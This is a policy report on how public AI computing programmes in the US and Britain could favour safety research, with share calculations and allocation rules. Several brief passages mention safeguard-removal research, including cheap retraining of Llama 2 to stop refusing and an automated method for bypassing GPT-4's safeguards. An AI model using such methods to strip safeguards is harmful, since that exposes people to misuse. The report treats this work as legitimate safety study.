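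University research is more likely to affect A and B, the productivity of the two kinds of work. If θ is 1 and companies don't change how they use their computing, a published method that makes performance work 10% more productive lowers s by about 9%, and one that makes safety work 10% more productive raises s by 10%. What researchers study therefore matters more here than the price of their computing. Jensen's *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary for general readers, similarly describes price changes alone as not "an especially promising way to improve safety".

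### A share test

A programme that mostly funds capabilities can still favour safety. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world does 100 units of AI research, of which 2 are safety research and 98 are capabilities research. A new public programme adds 1 unit, with a tenth going to safety and the rest to capabilities. Safety research then grows by 5%, and capabilities research by about 0.9%.

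Safety research grows by 5%, from 2 to 2.1 units, while capabilities research grows by about 0.9%, from 98 to 98.9. Safety's percentage gain is larger because it started so small.

| Programme's safety share | Growth in safety research | Growth in capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 0.5% |

The programme raises safety's share of the world's AI research if its own safety share is higher than the world's. In a sample of pilot projects, about 13% were mainly about safety, though the pilot's true share is very uncertain. A programme at 13% would raise the world's share if that share were 2%, but would slightly lower it if it were already 15%.

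Someone who cares about the ratio of safety to capabilities research might approve of the programme in the example. They worry that developers will build powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them, so they think it helps if safety research grows faster than capabilities research.

Someone who wants more time before dangerous AI systems arrive might not approve of the programme, because capabilities research still grows. Governments need time to write laws, and some safety questions may take years to answer however many people study them. This person would prefer a programme that paid only for safety research, and might prefer no programme to one that brings those systems closer.

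*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives some support to the second view. In Gan's model of a single AI company, slower capabilities research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each new level of capability arrives. But it also leaves people exposed for longer to the risks of existing AI models.

Gan's assumptions also allow a rough estimate of how much time the 0.9% represents. In his main scenario, AI advances from automating coding to outperforming the top experts in 18 months, and doubling the computing for capabilities research speeds up progress by about 41%. If the whole field behaved like this one company, 0.9% more capabilities research would shorten the 18 months by only about a day and a half. Many people who want more time would accept that in return for 5% more safety research, though they would find it harder to accept if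 public research affected capabilities much more than its size suggests.

### Are the sums too small to matter?

Some people would dismiss this question because public programmes are so small. The share test assumes that the programme adds 1% to the world's AI research, but the pilot's government machines have about 0.2% of the computing in the largest company data centre. If public research affected capabilities only in proportion to its computing, its effect would be too small to notice.

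But the ideas a programme funds can be used far beyond the computers it provides. If a public grant paid for a method that made training 1% more efficient, and SpaceXAI used it across Colossus 2, the saving would equal about 11,000 H100s, more than five times the capacity of the pilot's government machines. One successful paper could have more effect on capabilities or safety than everything else the programme did.

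Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of greater efficiency. More developers can reach a given level of performance, and each developer can reach a higher level for the same money. The companies with the most computing power usually stay ahead and are likely to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

Safety ideas can spread in the same way. For example, a test for hidden backdoors could protect every model developers apply it to. But companies have a stronger reason to adopt a method that cuts their costs than one that only makes their models safer, so the share test probably makes public spending look somewhat better for safety than it is. The size of this bias is unknown because nobody has measured how often companies adopt publicly funded safety methods.

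The small size of public programmes is a weaker argument against funding safety research, because safety is a much smaller field and the same sum buys a larger proportional increase.

### Work that serves both ends

Another objection is that nobody can sort research into safety and capabilities reliably enough for such calculations. Direct preference optimization helps developers make models less harmful, but its inventors also presented it as a cheaper way to train "capable, aligned language models". FlashAttention lets companies train models on longer texts and safety researchers with a few chips study how models handle them. Gan notes that genuine safety research can advance capabilities and that outsiders find the two hard to tell apart.

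The share test can account for some of this overlap. Suppose half of the programme's safety research also advanced capabilities as much as ordinary capabilities research does. Capabilities research would then effectively grow by 0.97% instead of 0.92%, while safety research would still grow by 5%. The overlap makes little difference because the safety part of the programme is small.

Mislabelling is more serious. If only a fifth of the work the programme labelled safety research really was safety research, safety and capabilities would each grow by 1%, and the advantage would disappear. An error of that size could easily go unnoticed in a programme that relies on broad labels such as "trustworthy AI".

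## Which rules for allocating computing would favour safety research?

Reserving part of a public computing programme for safety research, and having specialists decide what qualifies, would probably favour it more than the NAIRR pilot's present rules do. Paying researchers to study finished models would also help, and would cost a small fraction of what training new ones does. Extra review of large projects would make them less risky but would not move much computing to safety. The evidence comes from a few American and British programmes that differ in many ways, so it is hard to credit any single rule with their results.

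### Paying to study finished models

In June 2022, while the NAIRR Task Force was still working on its plan, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in Oxford, sent it a set of proposals. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) predicted that companies would increasingly keep their best models private and let outsiders use them through an application programming interface (API), which passes a request to a model on the company's computers and returns the answer. They proposed letting academics spend their NAIRR computing budgets on such models, whoever hosted them.

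Their main argument was cost. They estimated that a well-known study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 had needed less than $100 of computing. The study probably used at most 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each and got back an answer of similar length to each, or 400,000 tokens in total. At OpenAI's price of $0.06 per thousand tokens, that would have cost about $24. Training PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, cost between $9 million and $23 million, enough for a public programme to fund at least 90,000 bias studies at $100 each.

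Other kinds of safety research cost more. Running 100 million tokens through an open model with 400 billion parameters while recording its internal calculations might take 220 hours on an H100 chip and cost about $1,100 at $5 an hour. Hubble, the memorisation study that involved training new models, would cost at least $200,000 at commercial prices, which is still less than a fortieth of the low estimate of PaLM's cost.

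The pilot adopted part of this proposal by letting applicants ask for credits on commercial models. But each company's credits come with their own terms, whereas Heim and Anderljung wanted researchers to have one budget they could spend on any model.

Credits do not favour safety research unless someone restricts their use, as OpenAI does with most of its donation. The pilot shows applicants, as a good example, a request to use credits for answering questions on a public data website, which is a useful service but not safety research.

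### Structured access

GovAI's second proposal was for NAIRR to host models itself under structured access, which lets researchers use or inspect a model through a controlled interface without getting a copy. The host can check who the users are, limit what they do and look for suspicious activity, such as someone generating large amounts of political content. Under the proposal, most models would be easy to use, but researchers would have to apply to use those with a high potential for misuse, and the host could restrict the questions they asked or the changes they made.

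These controls matter most when users can retrain a model. In one experiment, researchers spent a few hundred dollars retraining Meta's Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. Anyone could download Llama 2, so Meta had no way to stop this. A host that keeps the model on its own machines can refuse the job or delete the result. But safety researchers need to run such experiments to learn how fragile a model's safeguards are, and a ban on all retraining would block them too. Heim and Anderljung wanted the platform to support both retraining and interpretability research.

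They expected companies to be hard to persuade. NAIRR could pay developers for access, protect their trade secrets with strong cybersecurity, and point out that the public trusts safety claims more when outsiders have checked them. They suggested starting with models that academics had trained on NAIRR machines, to show that the system worked.

The NAIRR pilot has mostly relied on each company's own interface. It also requires projects to make their results openly available, which is good for science but hard to reconcile with holding back a model that people could misuse.

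### Sharing one copy of a model

A commercial interface usually returns a model's answers but not the calculations behind them. The NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers study those calculations in open models. NDIF keeps a large model loaded on its own chips. A researcher sends it a short program specifying which of the model's internal numbers to record or change, and NDIF runs the experiment and returns the results.

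Research teams need much less hardware if they share one copy of a model. If 20 teams each loaded their own copy of a model with 400 billion parameters, they would need about 200 H100s, a tenth of all the government computing on the pilot's list. If they could take turns using one copy, they would need about ten.

The design also makes it less important to decide whose work counts as safety research. A team can't easily use a shared, finished model to train a large new one, so the facility mainly attracts people who want to understand how models work. Some of what they learn will help developers build more capable systems, but few other kinds of public computing fit a safety problem so closely.

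Extending this access to closed models would require the developers' consent and face technical obstacles. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists outside access to models as an unsolved problem and notes that broad access to some AI systems may conflict with keeping them secure. For example, a researcher who can read enough of a model's internal numbers might be able to reconstruct part of it.

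### More review for larger projects

GovAI's last proposal would require more care from projects that use more computing. A small project would describe its plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would make occasional spot checks. A very large project would follow the risk management framework from NIST, the government's standards agency, and go through a longer review, with rules on how the team could publish and use the model. NAIRR could also require an outside audit, or let a few dozen researchers try the model first and pay them for any flaws they found.

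Heim and Anderljung chose computing as the trigger because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because it is hard to predict how people will use a general-purpose model. They suggested setting the thresholds at a fraction of the computing used to train the leading models.

It is difficult to set a computing threshold for full review. Suppose the threshold were 1% of the estimated computing for GPT-4, or 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The language model project Hubble used 200,000 hours on A100 chips, which comes to about 9 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% of peak speed, a little under half the threshold. AlphaFold, the protein model, took far less, about 10^20 FLOP. A threshold low enough to require full review of a biological model of that size would also require it for Hubble and nearly every other attempt to train a language model.

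Heim and Anderljung anticipated this and recommended different thresholds for different fields. They also suggested stricter rules for high-risk uses such as health care, but warned that intended use alone is a poor guide, since someone could use a drug discovery tool to design chemical weapons.

The NAIRR Task Force wrote in its final plan that the resource was a chance to "design in" standards for responsible research. But none of the six criteria the pilot's reviewers use covers the risks of the model a project would produce. The omission has probably done little harm so far, because few pilot projects are large enough to build a dangerous general-purpose model. It would matter more for a programme on the scale of the 100,000 GPUs Anthropic proposed.

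Review also takes time, and a decision from the pilot can already take three months. Alam (2025), in slides on computing for physics, warns that research can become outdated while a team applies and waits for a supercomputer. GovAI's design limits this delay by requiring almost no review of small projects. But some of the largest academic experiments are safety studies like Hubble, so a rule based only on size could slow the research it was meant to encourage.

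### A cluster for safety research

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research group, runs a cluster of 256 A100 chips with its own support staff, and lets researchers use it for free to study the safety of machine learning. Researchers in other areas have to explain how their work would affect safety.

The CAIS cluster's 256 chips can provide about 2.2 million chip-hours a year if they run continuously. NAIRR projects of every kind get the equivalent of 2.6 million A100-hours a year on the pilot's two Illinois supercomputers. If safety projects received 13% of that, their share of a small sample of pilot projects, they would have about 340,000 hours, less than a sixth of what the CAIS cluster can provide. A fairly small cluster can therefore help safety researchers a great deal if it is reserved for them.

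CAIS lists about 50 projects that the cluster has supported. One developed an automated way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another built a lie detector for language models, which works by putting a set of unrelated questions to the model after a suspected lie. A third tested GPT models for bias, privacy leaks and other weaknesses, and won an outstanding paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The list also includes the Llama 2 retraining experiment.

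This is an impressive record for 256 chips, but the cluster isn't the only reason for it. Many of the researchers are established professors with other sources of support. David Bau of Northeastern, who leads NDIF, co-authored five of the listed papers. Nobody knows how many of the projects would have gone ahead on other machines.

The list also shows that safety is hard to define even for an organisation that specialises in it. One project uses machine learning to detect malicious Android apps, and another uses it to find security flaws in source code. Both are valuable, but they make other software safer and do not study the safety of AI itself.

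By September 2025, CAIS had restricted new outside applications for the cluster to researchers who already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy. Because another funder has already checked that the work is about safety, it is harder to relabel other work as safety research. The researchers also have money for salaries. But the rule shuts out people who are new to the field or whose ideas don't appeal to that funder.

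A government could fund a similar cluster, but it would face more pressure than a private donor to admit scientists from other fields, especially if chips were idle. It would also have to explain why its definition of safety excluded them.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain has a public programme much like NAIRR, also called the AI Research Resource (AIRR). When it was announced in 2023, safety was prominent among its purposes. The UK government promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team studying the risks of the most advanced models, priority access to the resource, and said it would also support the new AI Safety Institute. According to a list of the Taskforce's commitments published by techUK (2024), a trade association, the team helped set up the main supercomputer and planned to use it for "more compute intensive safety research".

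The AIRR's aims are now mostly economic and scientific. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* says the programme addresses a shortage of public computing, which it calls crucial for AI innovation and the government's "growth agenda".

The larger of its two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 NVIDIA chips of the H100 generation, about 2.7 times the government computing on the NAIRR pilot's list. The University of Cambridge runs the other. Cambridge's first AIRR machine, Dawn, had 1,024 Intel chips. In October 2026, a new system called Zenith, built with AMD, replaced Dawn on the list of machines available to applicants.

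UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has offered several ways in:

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in any sector | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research teams | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |
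| Open access (closed July 2026) | Researchers and developers in any sector | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

A member of staff reviews each application to the Gateway route, and successful teams should get access about a month after applying, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. If there isn't enough computing for all the good proposals, UKRI chooses partly by lottery and favours newcomers.

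The UK government's *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million hours of computing, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. It required applicants to review up to five proposals each from a different pool, so that they couldn't improve their own chances by marking down a rival. UKRI then sorted the proposals into three tiers. Those in the top tier received computing time first, and a partial lottery could decide among the rest until each pool's budget ran out. The earliest projects could start just over five weeks after the deadline.

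### Does Britain reserve computing for safety?

The open access call had six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. AI safety was not one of them. A safety team could have applied under AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software tools, but it would have had to present its work as something else. Such relabelling makes safety research harder to count.

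An earlier call, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), was even more clearly about capabilities. It invited researchers "developing frontier AI capabilities" in areas such as robotics and defence. The Gateway route is more open to safety research. Its examples of suitable topics include algorithms that resist attack, explain their decisions or reduce bias, though reviewers also ask how a project supports government priorities such as the industrial strategy.

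The UK government's safety team may get better access to computing than university researchers. A diagram from the UK's national science agency STFC (2024) included the AI Safety Institute among the bodies that would manage time on Isambard. But giving a government team priority does not help a professor or non-profit that wants to check its conclusions.

Britain does reserve computing for other purposes. Companies backed by Sovereign AI, a government venture fund, get dedicated access to Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. So a reserve for safety would be easy to administer if ministers wanted one.

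In October 2026, Nvidia made the largest recent offer of computing for British safety research, pledging $50 million a year in computing for five years to study the safety of autonomous AI agents at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. At $5 an hour, that would be 10 million GPU-hours a year, more than the whole open access call. An analyst quoted in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) warned that researchers who mainly use one company's tools may produce safety tests that reflect those tools. He recommended that the government insist on open publication and link the work to its own testing programme.

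### What the British evaluation found

In February 2025 the government hired a consultancy, London Economics, to evaluate AIRR. The contract notice (Contracts Finder, 2025) lists "safer AI" as one of the programme's objectives, along with better access to computing, more scientific output, a skilled workforce and wider use of AI.

The government published the results in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the evaluators called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of public infrastructure. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. About two-fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority said the benefits were worth the trouble of applying.

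These results support open competition as a way to get machines into use quickly. They are weaker evidence of the research's value, because they rely on what successful applicants said about a free service. Salmon describes gains in skills, innovation and partnerships but mentions no finding on safer AI, so the evaluation helps little in judging whether AIRR met that objective. The government would need to know how many computing hours went to safety projects and what those projects produced, which is difficult when the main calls have no safety category.

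Computing supply met demand during the period the evaluators studied, but they saw signs that this was ending as Sovereign AI and other new users arrived. Olson (2026) reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that by December 2026 Isambard-AI was running at more than 90% of capacity, and some applicants wanted ten times as much time as was available. Being a low priority harms a safety project only when the machine is full, because the priority list then determines which projects get time.

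### Reserving a share

A reserve would set aside some computing for safety research while keeping general access to the rest. For example, a fifth of the pilot's 2.6 million hours in Illinois would be 520,000 hours, enough each year for two projects the size of Hubble and six the size of the University of Utah's study of compressed models.

Reserving computing for safety research could lead applicants to relabel other work as safety research. Suppose real safety projects already get 13% of the computing and NSF reserves 20%. If no more safety researchers apply, NSF must either leave the other 7% idle or fill it with projects that only sound like safety research. Computing time can't be saved for later, so managers would feel pressure to accept those projects. NSF could avoid this by returning unclaimed hours to the general pool after each round. It should also let safety projects compete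 for the remaining 80%, or the reserve could end up limiting them to 20%.

A clear definition of safety research would help too. NSF's former Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance. The same test could keep a project to build a faster climate model out of the reserve, even if its title included the word "reliable". People who know the field would still have to decide borderline cases, such as a training method that makes a model both more obedient and more useful.

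Britain's review pools offer a way to do this. If safety proposals had their own pool, with its own budget and reviewers who work on safety, they wouldn't have to compete with fusion and cancer research for the approval of scientists in those fields. But reviewers in a small field might favour their colleagues and fashionable topics. A partial lottery among the good proposals would limit that somewhat.

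NSF could also check what teams do after they receive an award. In Britain's Innovator route, UKRI treated the first month as a trial for teams new to the system, and released the full award only when they had shown that their plans worked. A safety reserve could release half of a team's hours at the start and the rest after a specialist had read a short progress report. This would take less work than a long review before every project. Automatic monitoring is not yet a good substitute, since Reuel and colleagues list classifying computing workloads as another open problem.

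If a larger share of computing were reserved for safety research, it might go unclaimed because the pilot doesn't pay salaries. NSF or a philanthropy might also need to fund the researchers, as Schmidt Sciences does for new users of the CAIS cluster.

A NAIRR that served only safety researchers would probably lose many of its supporters, because universities, trade associations and members of Congress mostly back it for wide access. Reserving a modest share for safety research seems much less risky. SeedAI and ITI, the technology trade group, endorsed both the House version of the CREATE AI Act, which requires a share for safety and similar topics, and the Senate version, which doesn't. However, the House version sets no figure for that share, and supporters who accept a vague requirement might object to reserving a fifth or a third of the machines.

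### What the CREATE AI Act would require

The House bill would set aside a "significant percentage" of computing for safety and related subjects, but it doesn't define the phrase, so NSF could choose 5% or 30% and claim to have followed the law.

The bill's rule that such projects come first when demand exceeds supply could have more effect. Researchers have asked the pilot for many times the computing it can provide, so safety projects would probably be among the first to receive computing in almost every round, whatever percentage NSF chose.

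Safety researchers would share this priority with many others, because the bill also gives it to "other topics" in the public interest. A stronger priority would give a cancer researcher, for example, more reason to argue that cancer qualifies. NSF could respond by giving AI safety a separate share within the broader category.

The House text would also allow most of what GovAI proposed. It provides for structured access if there is funding, and the operator's policies for users could include more review for larger projects. The Senate text would leave nearly all of this to NSF.

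NSF could issue another call that prioritizes safety, as the pilot's first one did, without waiting for either bill. But it replaced that first call within a few months, and without a law it could replace a new one too. Congress could make the House requirement harder to evade by adding a minimum percentage for AI safety alone and an annual public count of the computing hours that safety projects receive.
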